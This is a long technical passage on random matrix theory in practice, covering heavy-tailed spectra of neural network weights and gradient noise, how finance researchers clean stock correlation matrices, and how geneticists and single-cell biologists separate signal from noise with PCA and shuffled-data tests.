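Martin and Mahoney computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for trained weight matrices W with N rows. They retrained LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s, and found that the Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the bulk of one layer's eigenvalues well. The bulk had an edge near 3.5, and outliers reached almost to 25. In the larger AlexNet they found no visible edge. The eigenvalues of its three fully connected layers tailed off roughly as power laws, with fitted exponents between 2.2 and 3.1.

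Martin and Mahoney modelled such layers as random matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries. They added that the actual weights need not be heavy-tailed, because they used the random matrix to represent strong correlations. They list a power law as the limiting spectrum for entries with exponents between 2 and 4, but the theorems give the Marchenko–Pastur law, with the share of eigenvalues outside it approaching zero as the matrix grows. The spectrum of a finite matrix of this kind can still look like a power law over a limited range.

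Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, reject independent heavy-tailed entries as an explanation, because trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed entries. They model matrices built from a network's learned features instead. The probability density of such a matrix M after training is proportional to

(det M)^(−α) exp(−β tr(ΣM⁻¹)) π(M),

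where π is its density before training and Σ depends on the task. The exponential factor makes very small eigenvalues unlikely. The determinant penalises large ones only as a power, so a long upper tail is possible. The full model, called the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur ensemble, adds a parameter for how strongly neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other. More structure in the matrix weakens the repulsion and makes the tail heavier.

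In this model, the tail can come from correlations in the data, late-stage training or restrictions on the eigenvectors. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that data alone can't explain the tail, because different architectures trained on the same data have different power laws. They assume a form for the density, generalising from a few tractable cases. The model shows that light-tailed entries are compatible with the observed spectra, but other models might produce the same curves.

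Fitted exponents are also hard to interpret. Loftus found that an exponent fitted to one layer's largest eigenvalues predicted test accuracy very well when the share of wrong training labels varied (a cross-validated R² of 0.984). It predicted accuracy poorly when the labels were clean and the network's size and training settings varied (0.167). For a typical network, moving the cutoff for the fit changed the exponent from 1.47 to 1.87. Outliers were not a reliable sign of useful learning either. In one layer, 6.4 percent of eigenvalues were above the edge after training on real labels, compared with 76 percent after training on shuffled labels, which the network could only memorise.

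### Correlation traps

Shuffling all the entries of a matrix separates the two kinds of power law. It destroys correlations but keeps every value, so any outlier eigenvalue that remains must come from the values. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, call these remaining outliers correlation traps and use them as a sign of overfitting. To find them, they shuffle a layer's weights, fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the new spectrum, and count the eigenvalues that exceed the curve's upper edge by more than an allowance for Tracy–Widom fluctuations.

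Their experiments concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later. They trained three networks far beyond that point, until accuracy on unseen data fell again while training accuracy stayed near 100 percent. In a small digit classifier, the first layer had no traps before or during grokking and an average of 7.5 during the late decline. A transformer trained on modular addition also went from none to an average of about five per weight matrix. The trap counts therefore distinguished the late decline from the period before grokking, which training accuracy could not do.

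The name is misleading, because correlations cannot survive the shuffle. When Prakash and Martin, as a control, drew each entry independently from the layer's list of weights, with replacement, the classifier averaged 33.8 traps in its late phase, compared with 34.0 after ordinary shuffling. Independent entries with the right distribution are therefore enough to produce the traps.

Prakash and Martin argue that the traps are more complex than a few large weights. Subtracting each layer's mean hardly changed the count, which rules out a nonzero mean as the explanation. Setting as many of the largest weights to zero as there were traps reduced the total only from 38.2 to 22.8. But zeroing those weights also lowers the variance of the rest, which lowers the size at which a weight produces an outlier, so slightly smaller weights can then produce traps. That threshold is already low in these small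 layers, about 14 standard deviations for a 200 × 200 matrix and 7 for the 200 × 10 output layer. The earlier *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes traps as "specific atypicalities in the weight matrix elements", which is closer to what the procedure measures.

The count can still be a useful warning. Removing traps during further training raised the classifier's test accuracy from 50.3 to 64.5 percent, while ordinary training left it at 50.8 percent. A matched edit to the largest weights raised it to 58.9 percent, so large weights account for much of the effect but perhaps not all. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, but did not test whether they affect the models' behaviour.

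### Whether gradient noise has infinite variance

Researchers have disagreed about the same question for the entries of gradients. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan found that one component of the loss's curvature had a power-law spectrum instead of a Marchenko–Pastur one. Papyan suggested a possible link to a 2019 claim by Umut Şimşekli and co-authors that gradient noise, the difference between a small batch's gradient and the whole dataset's, follows an α-stable distribution. All α-stable distributions except the Gaussian have infinite variance.

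The claim can't be literally true for a finite dataset at fixed parameters, because there are only finitely many possible batches. It can still describe the noise well over the range of values that occur in practice. Abhishek Panigrahi and co-authors disputed even this, finding that the noise looked Gaussian with batches of 256 or more, at least early in training.

Zeke Xie and co-authors traced much of the disagreement to whether the noise is measured across parameters or across batches. Şimşekli's group had pooled the noise of different parameters, which assumes that every parameter's noise has the same distribution. In tests published in 2023, Xie's group found power-law tails across the parameters of a single gradient, but usually not across batches for a single parameter.

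Pooled noise can look heavy-tailed just because its variance differs between parameters, even if each parameter's noise is Gaussian. For example, if 90 percent of parameters have noise of variance 0.5 and the rest have variance 5.5, the pooled values have a kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance) of 9.75. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a Student's t with five degrees of freedom has 9.

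Training can produce genuine heavy tails in how the parameters fluctuate from step to step, for example when each update multiplies the previous deviation by a random factor that is sometimes greater than 1. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this the Kesten phenomenon and note that, in the form studied so far, it seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. The spread of gradients across examples at one checkpoint need not resemble these fluctuations.

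The correction for a gradient matrix depends on whether the heavy tails occur across parameters or across examples. Heavy tails across parameters mean unequal noise variances, which shift the edge to a position we can calculate with Lee and Schnelli's formula. If a single parameter's gradients have heavy tails across examples, one example can create an outlier by itself, and the fourth-moment condition applies.

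## Practice in finance: which correlations between stocks survive

Researchers in finance have compared stock correlations with the Marchenko–Pastur law since the late 1990s. They use a table of returns, the relative changes in price, with a row for each stock and a column for each day. Investors need the correlations because stocks that fall together make a portfolio riskier. They can check an estimate by building a portfolio from it and measuring how much the portfolio fluctuates over the following months, a kind of check that researchers studying neural network training rarely make.

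### How much of the S&P 500 looks like noise

*Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* (Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, 1999) studied 406 stocks from the S&P 500 index over 1,309 days between 1991 and 1996. With γ = 0.31, the upper edge of the eigenvalues for noise of variance 1 is 2.42. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times that, or roughly 61. Its eigenvector had similar weights on all the stocks, so it was a common mode in which the market rose and fell as a whole.

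The market accounted for 15 percent of the total variance, so Laloux and colleagues lowered the noise variance to 0.85, which moved the edge to 2.06. Several other eigenvalues were still above it. They then fitted the noise variance to the histogram and got 0.74, which put the edge at 1.79. The fitted curve described 94 percent of the eigenvalues well, and the other 6 percent, about 24, were above the edge.

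The 94 percent figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the noise variance was chosen to make the curve fit. But the eigenvectors supported the same interpretation without any fitting. The weights of the eigenvectors inside the bulk followed the Gaussian distribution expected of random directions, while those of the market eigenvector clearly did not.

### The market and the sectors

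Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues found much the same in half-hourly returns in *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series* (1999). With 6,448 measurements for each of the 1,000 largest US companies, the edge was at 1.94, and the largest eigenvalue was about 50. Their longer study, *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001), examined what the outliers represented.

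Nearly all the weights in the first eigenvector had the same sign. Plerou and colleagues used them to build a portfolio, and its returns had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the S&P 500. They then removed this shared movement from every stock's returns and computed the correlations again. The next eigenvector involved about 300 large companies. Most of the others corresponded to industries, such as computers and electronics, banks, oil and gas, car makers, drug makers and paper manufacturers.

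PCA had no access to the industry codes, so the match is good evidence that these patterns are real. One eigenvector mixed telecommunications, metal mining and banking, and Plerou and colleagues noticed that the firms did a lot of business in Latin America. The shared region is a plausible explanation, but it is weaker evidence because they found it after reading the list of firms.

They also compared eigenvectors from different periods, measuring their overlap by the cosine of the angle between them. In the half-hourly data, the market eigenvector had an overlap of about 0.85 with its counterpart a year later. In daily returns for 422 stocks, the overlap was still about 0.8 after 30 years. The other outliers were less stable the closer they were to the edge.

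Sampling noise explains part of this decline. The half-hourly comparison used windows of 1,612 measurements, so γ was 0.62. For a spike of 3, the formula for the squared cosine gives an expected overlap of 0.65 between two independent samples, even if the true pattern never changes. For the market mode, it gives 0.99. The observed overlap was 0.85, which suggests that the market mode drifted, although it was the most stable pattern.

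### Why the common mode comes out first

The variances in a correlation matrix add up to p. A large common mode accounts for much of that total and leaves less for the noise, so an edge calculated with σ² = 1 is too high for the remaining eigenvalues.

Suppose the 1,000 losses measured under 250 perturbations all rise and fall together, because some perturbations damage the whole model more than others. Each loss has variance 1, of which 0.3 comes from this shared movement. Within a group of 51 losses, the remaining fluctuations have a pairwise correlation of 0.1.

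1. With σ² = 1, the edge is 9. The common mode has an eigenvalue of about 304. The group's eigenvalue is about 7.4, so it appears to be noise.
2. Removing the common mode leaves a variance of 696 spread over 999 eigenvalues. The new estimate of σ² is 0.70 and the edge falls to 6.3. The group is now an outlier.
3. Removing the group as well gives σ² = 0.69 and an edge of 6.2. The next eigenvalue is also about 6.2, so there is no clear evidence of another pattern.

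The third step needs care because after two removals the estimate of σ² is already about 1 percent too low. Without Kritchman and Nadler's correction, errors can compound, since each false pattern removed lowers the edge and makes the next one easier to find.

Refitting σ² is enough if the common mode affects every loss equally. If it doesn't, the losses are left with unequal noise. For example, if half of them keep a variance of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the true edge is 6.5 instead of 6.3. Plerou and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting

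return of stock i at time t = αᵢ + βᵢM(t) + εᵢ(t),

where M(t) is the common mode and βᵢ is the stock's sensitivity to it. They then computed correlations between the residuals εᵢ, which puts every residual back on the same scale. Subtracting the same average from every stock would undercorrect the sensitive ones and overcorrect the others.

The researcher should first check that the leading eigenvector is a common mode. If its weights are concentrated on a third of the examples, removing it would discard group structure.

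### Clipping and its successors

Laloux's group also proposed eigenvalue clipping to clean the correlation matrix. It keeps every eigenvalue above the edge, replaces the others with their average so that the total variance stays the same, and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) still uses this method.

In *Cleaning large correlation matrices*, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) point out two faults in clipping. First, the ratio p/n often puts the edge in the wrong place for financial data, partly because returns are slightly correlated in time. Second, clipping leaves the outliers at their inflated sample values. For a large outlier, the true variance along the sample eigenvector is about 2γ lower than the sample value.

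Bun and colleagues recommend a rotationally invariant estimator. It keeps the sample eigenvectors, on the assumption that the researcher has no prior knowledge of their directions, and replaces the eigenvalues using Ledoit and Péché's method. For the k-th eigenvalue the estimate is

ξₖ = λₖ / |1 − γ + γz g(z)|², with z = λₖ − i/√p,

where g is the Stieltjes transform computed from the other sample eigenvalues. In a large table of pure noise this gives 1 throughout the bulk, as it should. In tables of ordinary size it underestimates the smallest eigenvalues, so Bun and colleagues correct those separately, then sort the results and rescale them to preserve the total. The version they tested requires γ below 1.

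### Predicted and realised risk

The standard test uses the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of stocks whose value should fluctuate least. Each eigenvector enters this portfolio in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalues matter most. With 500 unrelated stocks and 1,000 days of data, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about 0.09, even though every true eigenvalue is 1. The portfolio therefore gives large weights to combinations of stocks that happened to fluctuate little in the sample.

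Bun and colleagues calculate the damage for large tables in which the true correlations don't change. If R² is the lowest variance achievable with the true matrix, then

predicted variance = (1 − γ)R² and realised variance = R²/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.5, an investor who uses the raw matrix will see four times the predicted variance.

Plerou and colleagues tried this with real stocks, choosing portfolios from the 1994 correlations and measuring their risk in 1995. The realised variance exceeded the prediction by 170 percent. For a table of that shape, the formula predicts an excess of about 110 percent from sampling noise alone, so drift and heavy tails probably contributed the rest. When they kept only the 13 largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and reset its diagonal to 1, the excess fell to 25 percent.

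A portfolio can be risky even if its risk was predicted accurately, so Bun and colleagues compared the realised risk. They estimated correlations among 500 stocks from 1,000 days of returns, held each portfolio for the next 60 days, and repeated this over decades of data. To isolate the effect of the correlations, they first divided the returns by an estimate of each day's volatility (the standard deviation of returns). The table gives the average annualised volatility of the minimum-variance portfolios, in percent.

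| Correlation matrix | US | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotationally invariant estimator | 10.4 | 13.2 | 30.0 |
| Clipping | 10.6 | 13.6 | 30.4 |
| Linear shrinkage | 10.5 | 13.2 | 29.5 |
| Raw sample matrix | 11.6 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| Identity matrix (all correlations ignored) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 31.6 |

Linear shrinkage averages the raw matrix with the identity. The standard errors are 0.1 to 0.3 points for the US and Europe but almost 3 points for Japan, so the ranking of methods there is unreliable. In the US and Europe, using the raw matrix worked much better than ignoring correlations, and cleaning it helped further. The choice of cleaning method mattered less. In the US, clipping alone achieved about five sixths of the best improvement.

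Rice found a larger benefit in a 2026 test on 49 industry portfolios. In one comparison, clipping and linear shrinkage each cut realised volatility roughly in half, to just under 12 percent.

In a test that needs no portfolio theory, Bun and colleagues also used each sample eigenvector as a set of portfolio weights and measured the portfolio's variance in later periods. The average variance closely followed the estimates ξₖ for US stocks, but for Japanese stocks it did so only after they raised γ by 20 percent, as if there had been fewer days of data.

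### Is the bulk really empty?

The most serious objection to clipping is that the bulk can contain weak patterns even when the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits well. Bun and colleagues obtained a convincing fit to the spectrum of 450 US stocks with a model that has no flat noise level. In their model, the true eigenvalues follow a power law, perhaps because economic sectors vary so much in size.

As further evidence for an empty bulk, Plerou and colleagues found that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues matched those of a purely random matrix almost perfectly. But they also note that random matrices with very different spectra can share the same spacings. A matrix with many weak patterns might pass this test too.

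They also found real structure in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These gave large weights of opposite sign to the most strongly correlated pairs of stocks, such as Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, which had a correlation of 0.64. Two such stocks move together, so the difference between them varies little. Clipping raises these eigenvalues to the average, which erases this information.

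Whether the bulk helps predict future risk is a better test of it than its shape. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna, 2025) trained a neural network to minimise a portfolio's variance over the next five days by replacing the eigenvalues of a stock correlation matrix and keeping the eigenvectors. The network could have used differences between eigenvalues in the bulk, but in effect it learned something close to clipping. It made those eigenvalues much more equal than a leading shrinkage method did, and the values it gave them hardly changed from one set of stocks to another.

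This is good evidence that the individual bulk eigenvalues carry little information about risk in the following week. The network could not change the eigenvectors, so the result doesn't rule out patterns in the bulk. Someone who knew the industries in advance could still find a small sector there.

### Drift and heavy tails

Correlations between stocks change over time. Plerou and colleagues found that the average correlation was highest in the seven-year period that included the crash of October 1987. Investors who use a longer history therefore reduce sampling noise but mix in market conditions that no longer apply. Bun and colleagues compared eigenvectors from 2004–2008 with those from 2008–2013. The bulk eigenvectors changed about as much as expected from sampling noise. The leading eigenvectors changed more, and the market mode changed most.

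Bongiorno and colleagues note that the proof behind the best shrinkage formulas assumes finite twelfth moments, but stock returns have heavy tails, with exponents near four. Their network also learned how to weight past returns and limit their size. It gave half the total weight to the most recent 40 percent of a 1,200-day window and kept little except the sign of returns more than about a year old.

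In 1,000 simulated investment histories with 300 stocks each, the network's portfolios had a volatility of 10.9 percent, compared with 11.1 for the shrinkage method and 11.7 for the raw matrix. But the network traded far more, replacing more than its entire holdings every five days, and these simulations ignored trading costs. In a separate test with 1,000 stocks, realistic costs and no short selling (betting on a price fall), its portfolios still had the lowest volatility, at 11.9 percent, compared with 12.4 or more for the other ways of estimating correlations.

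When short selling was banned, the older cleaning methods made almost no difference. In the simulations with 300 stocks, both the raw matrix and the shrinkage method gave 14.2 percent, while the network gave 13.5. The ban stops investors from exploiting the combinations of stocks that the raw matrix gets most wrong. A test can therefore fail to show a cleaning method's benefit because it doesn't use the part of the matrix that was cleaned.

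*Physics-Informed Singular-Value Learning for Cross-Covariances Forecasting in Financial Markets* (Manolakis, 2026) applied a similar approach to covariances between two sets of variables. The learned correction improved predictions for later periods and remained stable with large numbers of stocks, where the formula from random matrix theory deteriorated. Part of the gain in such work probably comes from forecasting how correlations will change, not only from removing noise.

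### What carries over to training

Common-mode removal applies directly to loss tables, because the first eigenvector of a loss table will often be a common mode. The average loss can be used in the same way as the S&P 500 index. If the first eigenvector's time course follows it closely, the researcher can regress it out of each loss, standardise the residuals and refit the noise level. The common mode may still be interesting and is worth analysing separately.

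Testing eigenvectors on new data may be the most useful lesson to carry over from finance. The researcher takes an eigenvector found in the first 250 perturbations, makes 250 new ones, removes the common mode from both sets, and measures the variance of the same weighted sum of losses. The variance should be about 3 for the group of 51, whereas a direction that PCA found in pure noise would give 1, plus or minus 0.09. This test doesn't depend on the Tracy–Widom law or on the exact position of the edge. It requires the new perturbations to be independent of the old ones, and unequal noise variances can still inflate the measured variance if the eigenvector gives more weight to volatile examples.

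The financial version of the test does not work for checkpoints, because training is supposed to change the model, whereas an investor hopes that next year's correlations will resemble this year's. If a network learns a skill between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the losses that depend on it may fall together during that period and then stay flat. Their shared pattern would be real but have almost no variance later in the run, so failing a test on later checkpoints is not evidence of noise.

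Unlike investors, researchers can repeat a training run with a different random seed and test the eigenvector over the same range of steps. Random perturbations of a finished model are closer to the financial ideal, because the model no longer changes.

The formulas for portfolio risk are less useful for studying training because they require more measurements than variables, while tables from training usually have far more variables than measurements. The formulas also measure the harm done by the smallest eigenvalues, but people who interpret training data mostly look at the largest. Clipping can improve a covariance matrix, but it helps interpretation only by choosing which eigenvectors to keep.

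When stocks have histories of different lengths, analysts sometimes estimate each covariance from the dates the two stocks share. *End-to-End Neural Shrinkage of Indefinite Pairwise Correlation Matrices for Small-Cap-Inclusive Portfolios* (2026) explains that the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, and that the usual random matrix methods assume a complete table. A neural network researcher who recorded some examples at only some checkpoints would have the same problem, and would need to restrict the analysis to the complete part of the table or simulate a null with the same gaps.

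## Practice in genomics and the use of shuffled data

Geneticists use PCA to find groups of related people or similar cells. They often have separate records of each person's population or each cell's type, so they can check whether the groups they find from the eigenvalues are real.

### Testing for population structure

Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, introduced a formal test of whether a sample of people comes from one population or several. The test uses a table of markers, which are places in the genome with two possible variants. Each entry counts a person's copies of one variant: 0, 1 or 2. People are the variables and markers are the measurements, so p is the number of people, n is the number of markers, and γ is usually far below 1.

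Counts of rare variants vary less than counts of common ones, so they need normalising. For a variant with frequency f, Patterson and colleagues subtract the average count, 2f, and divide by √(f(1 − f)). In a randomly mating population, the normalised counts then have the same variance for every variant. The typical size of genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency from one generation to the next, is proportional to the same square root.

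With K distinct populations, the true covariance matrix has K − 1 large eigenvalues, and each of their eigenvectors gives the same weight to everyone in the same population. The researcher compares the largest sample eigenvalue with the Tracy–Widom law, sets it aside if it is significant, and tests the next one, continuing until an eigenvalue is not significant, as Johnstone did with the speech recordings.

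Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 people from a single population, with 5,000 independent markers. The largest eigenvalue followed the Tracy–Widom law closely, especially in the upper tail, which matters most for a test. When they simulated two populations instead, the first eigenvalue was overwhelmingly significant and the second followed the law.

### The effective number of markers

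People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring markers are correlated and 5,000 of them carry less information than 5,000 independent ones. Patterson and colleagues estimate an effective number of markers from the eigenvalues themselves. If p′ = p − 1 is the number of nonzero eigenvalues after centring, the estimate is

n′ = (p′ + 2)(Σλᵢ)² / (p′Σλᵢ² − (Σλᵢ)²).

In a large table, this is approximately 1/n′ = 1/PR − 1/p′, where PR is the participation ratio. More unequal eigenvalues give a smaller n′ and therefore a higher edge. Real structure also makes the eigenvalues more unequal, which makes the test more conservative.

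For correlated measurements, this estimate matches the covariance version of the effective number. It therefore suits genetic tables, where γ is usually small. With 1,000 losses and 250 draws from a sampling chain, it would put the edge far too low.

Even in genetics, the estimate n′ can fail when the correlation is uneven. Patterson and colleagues simulated markers in blocks of identical copies. Half the blocks had one marker, a quarter had two, an eighth had three, and so on. The largest eigenvalue no longer followed the Tracy–Widom law, because a long block repeats the same information many times. With 100 people and 5,000 markers, the edge computed from n′ is about 1.55, while the true edge is near 1.58. The difference is about twice the scale of the Tracy–Widom fluctuations, which is enough to make nearly half of all null tables look significant.

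They fixed this by predicting each marker from the ones just before it and testing only the prediction errors. Using one preceding marker was enough to restore the fit. Hamilton and colleagues apply the same idea to economic time series by using forecast errors.

### How different two populations must be

The usual measure of the difference between populations is F_ST, which compares the genetic variation between them with the variation within them. For two populations of equal size, Patterson and colleagues' model gives a spike of about 1 + pF_ST. Setting this equal to the detection threshold, 1 + √(p/n), gives

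F_ST = 1/√(np).

The threshold depends only on the total number of genotypes. With 1,000 people and 100,000 markers, it is 0.0001. A typical difference between northern and southern Europe is 0.006, so Patterson and colleagues predicted that most large human datasets would show some structure. Researchers can also use the formula to decide how much data to collect. Detecting a difference of 0.006 requires comfortably more than about 28,000 genotypes, which is the number from 100 people and 280 markers.

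They tested the prediction on simulated tables with about a million genotypes and between 32 and 256 people, for which the threshold is about 0.001. They found no significant structure when the difference was below the threshold, and the evidence quickly became overwhelming as the difference rose above it. Above the threshold, adding genotypes by including more people helped more than adding the same number by including more markers.

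The limit seems to apply beyond PCA. Patterson and colleagues also ran STRUCTURE, a program that fits an explicit genetic model, on two simulated populations of 50 people with 1,600 markers. Both methods failed below the predicted threshold of 0.0025 and succeeded above it.

François and Gain (2021), in *A spectral theory for Wright's inbreeding coefficients and related quantities*, propose a different threshold, (1/√n + 1/√(p − 1))². For 100 samples and 10,000 markers, it is 1.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from Patterson's formula. Their threshold is essentially the Marchenko–Pastur edge as a share of the total variance, so it applies to an F_ST calculated from the sample, whereas Patterson's applies to the true difference between populations. Most of the gap arises because, with 100 samples, noise alone contributes about 1 percent to the F_ST calculated from the sample.

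François and Gain also tested groups created by PCA from a single population. They simulated 100 samples and split them in two by the sign of each sample's weight in the first component. The groups had an average F_ST of about 1.1 percent, although the split reflected only noise. None of the 200 simulated tables passed their test for real populations, but 21 percent passed when there were only ten samples and about 1,000 markers.

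### Finding the cause of a significant eigenvalue

A significant eigenvalue is evidence against the null, but it doesn't identify the cause. Patterson and colleagues tried to explain every significant eigenvector in their data, and some of the explanations were unrelated to population history. In one African dataset, the fourth component separated some San individuals from others because the sample included relatives. In a medical study, a component correlated with the plastic plates on which the laboratory had processed the DNA.

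Missing data can also create structure, because laboratories fail to read some genotypes more often than others. Patterson and colleagues recommend replacing every missing entry with 1 and every other entry with 0, then running the same test. If the resulting table has significant eigenvectors that resemble those of the real data, the original result is suspect.

They also compared the eigenvectors with known population labels, which the test had not used, and the two agreed in three datasets. One of these datasets had samples from 12 populations. The Tracy–Widom test found more components in it than the four found earlier by a rule that ignores the number of markers.

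The test was unreliable on markers chosen because they differ strongly between Africans and Europeans. In a sample of African Americans, it found dozens of significant components that Patterson and colleagues did not believe had any genetic meaning. The first component was still accurate, with a correlation of 0.995 with each person's estimated European ancestry. Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues (2011), in *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets*, noted that nobody had adequately checked how often the test gives false positives in large, complex datasets.

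François and Gain's check of the remaining variation can show that the groups were described wrongly. They removed the difference between two populations and compared the largest remaining eigenvalue with the value predicted for noise. The eigenvalue was 0.42 percent of the variance for Han Chinese and Utah residents of European ancestry, below the predicted 0.48 percent. It was 0.75 percent for the Utah sample and African Americans, above the predicted 0.52 percent. African Americans differ in how much European ancestry they have, so treating the sample as two uniform groups leaves real structure in the remaining variation.

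PCA produces waves whenever genetic similarity fades smoothly with geographic distance, much as it does when applied to a random walk. In the 1970s Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and co-workers began to map the principal components of human genetic variation, and they interpreted gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. The eigenvalues can be highly significant, because people who live near each other are more closely related, but the shape of a wave is poor evidence of a migration.

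All of these problems can also arise in a loss table. Near-copies of a text act like relatives in genetic data, and four copies whose losses move together have a spike of 4, which is enough to produce an outlier in the running example. Losses computed on different machines or with different numerical precision could form groups like those from the laboratory plates. Before attributing a significant eigenvector to a learned mechanism, a researcher should check whether one of these problems, or a simple property such as a token's frequency or position, explains it.

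### Count noise in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of thousands of cells. The procedure destroys each cell, so researchers cannot measure it twice. The counts are also very noisy, and in some datasets more than 90 percent of them are zero.

In *Quasi-universality in single-cell sequencing data* (2018), Luis Aparicio and co-authors used random matrix theory to decide how many components to keep. About 95 percent of the eigenvalues fitted the theory's predictions for noise. They attributed about 3 percent to the large number of zeros in the data, which can create false patterns, and the remaining 2 percent to biology. Biologists have since used their program, Randomly, in studies of tissue, including *A single-cell atlas of the mouse and human prostate*.

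Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed in *scLENS* that ordinary preprocessing can easily create false patterns. They made a table of random counts for 2,000 cells, in which 2,000 genes had Poisson counts and 8,000 were mostly zero. After the usual normalisation, no eigenvalue exceeded the Tracy–Widom threshold. They then halved the Poisson counts in 400 cells, as if the equipment had captured less RNA from them. About 400 eigenvalues now exceeded the threshold, although the table still contained no biological pattern.

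The normalisation first divides each cell's counts by their total, which should have removed this difference. But it later rescales each gene, which greatly enlarges the few nonzero values of genes that are mostly zero, especially in the cells with low counts. Those 400 cells therefore had much larger values overall than the rest, like perturbations that disturb every loss more than usual. Dividing each cell's values by their root-sum-square removed all the false signals.

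In a real dataset with three cell clusters, this correction reduced the number of significant components from 33 to 6. Kim and colleagues then added a sparse random table of 0s and 1s to the counts and kept only the three components that persisted despite this small disturbance. In a mixture of blood cells, the same two steps reduced the number from 84 to 42 and then to 13.

Kim and colleagues compared their program, scLENS, with 11 others on 39 real and simulated datasets, and it had the best average scores for recovering known cell types. The program Randomly did worse than several that simply kept 50 components. As total counts varied more between cells in further tests, scLENS reduced the number of components it kept from 49 to 19 and still separated the cell types. A good threshold is therefore of little use if the normalisation has already distorted the noise.

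### Equalising the noise in both directions

Biwhitening rescales the rows and columns together so that the noise variance averages 1 along each row and each column. It was first developed for Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, so each count is also an estimate of its own noise variance. Using these estimates, the algorithm alternately adjusts the row and column factors until both sets of averages equal 1. In a simulation in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (2021), a 300 × 1,000 table contained ten patterns, but its original eigenvalues decayed gradually and did not reveal them. After biwhitening, ten eigenvalues stood clearly above the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

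Stanley, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled PCA separates signal from noise in omics count data*, built the idea into a program called BiPCA, which allows the variance to be a quadratic function of the mean. Chardès (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory-guided sparse PCA for single-cell RNA-seq data*, made no assumption about how the variance depends on the mean and estimated the variances directly from the table, so the method also suits data that are no longer counts and, in principle, losses. In data from all seven sequencing technologies tested, the eigenvalues fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law more closely with this method than after standard preprocessing.

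Chardès first calculated the expected spectrum from the estimated variances, without rescaling the data. The curve matched the bulk well but misplaced the edge, because the edge is sensitive to a few extreme variance estimates. Researchers who use Lee and Schnelli's formula with estimated variances could have the same problem. Rescaling the data avoids it by returning the expected edge to (1 + √γ)².

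Chardès then used sparse PCA to improve the eigenvectors, choosing its settings so that the corrected directions were about as far from the sample eigenvectors as random matrix theory predicts for the true ones. Too strong a preference for sparsity destroyed the signal. To test the method, Chardès took 3,000 cells from each dataset and treated the components of the full dataset, which had at least 30,000 cells, as the truth. The correction reduced the squared distance to those components by about 30 percent on average. Classifying cell types with the corrected components also worked about as well as using ordinary PCA with ten times as many cells.

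Chardès notes that, despite the good fit, data from more cells could reveal further correlations. Bioconductor's *Principal components analysis*, a manual for single-cell software, warns that the automatic rules have limitations, such as assuming independent and identically distributed noise, and suggests repeating the analysis with different numbers of components.

### Parallel analysis

A researcher can make a null table out of the data instead of modelling the noise. John Horn introduced the basic idea, called parallel analysis, in 1965. The common version today shuffles the real data, and *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets it out as an algorithm. For a table of losses, it works as follows.

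1. Subtract each example's mean loss.
2. Shuffle each example's losses across the draws, using a different random order for every example.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 shuffled tables.
5. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than the largest eigenvalue of every shuffled table. Compare the second eigenvalue with the shuffled tables' second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

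Comparing the real table with 19 shuffled ones gives a 5 percent test. If the losses are independent of one another and across draws, the real table is just another random ordering, so its largest eigenvalue has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding those of all 19 shuffled tables.

Shuffling keeps every value of every loss, so it accounts for volatile losses and extreme entries, both of which make the textbook edge wrong. In the earlier example with 100 volatile losses, the shuffled tables would have their largest eigenvalues near the correct edge of 16.6 instead of the textbook 9. An extreme entry stays in the table, so it produces a similar outlier in the shuffled versions and doesn't look significant.

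### Strong patterns hide weak ones

For decades, people used parallel analysis because it seemed to work. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that it reliably finds large components in certain models with many variables, but misses smaller ones. Shuffling destroys the correlations that a pattern creates but keeps the variance that the pattern adds to each variable, so the shuffled tables contain more noise than the original data.

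In the earlier example with a common mode, a group of 51 losses had an eigenvalue of 7.4, above the real noise edge of about 6.3. Shuffling preserves each loss's full variance of 1, so the shuffled tables have an edge near 9 and the method misses the group. *Deterministic parallel analysis* calls this effect shadowing.

That paper proposes deflation, which removes each detected component before testing the next, much as Plerou and colleagues removed the market mode from stock returns. Instead of shuffling the data, it also calculates the edge of the shuffled tables directly from the variables' variances, which is faster and gives the same answer every time. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) argues that even the improved versions are still sensitive to very strong patterns.

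### Flipping signs

Shuffling also fails when some draws are noisier than others. In the earlier example with 25 unusually noisy draws, the real noise edge was near 30. Shuffling spreads the large values evenly over all the draws and lowers the edge to about 9, which makes many noise eigenvalues look significant.

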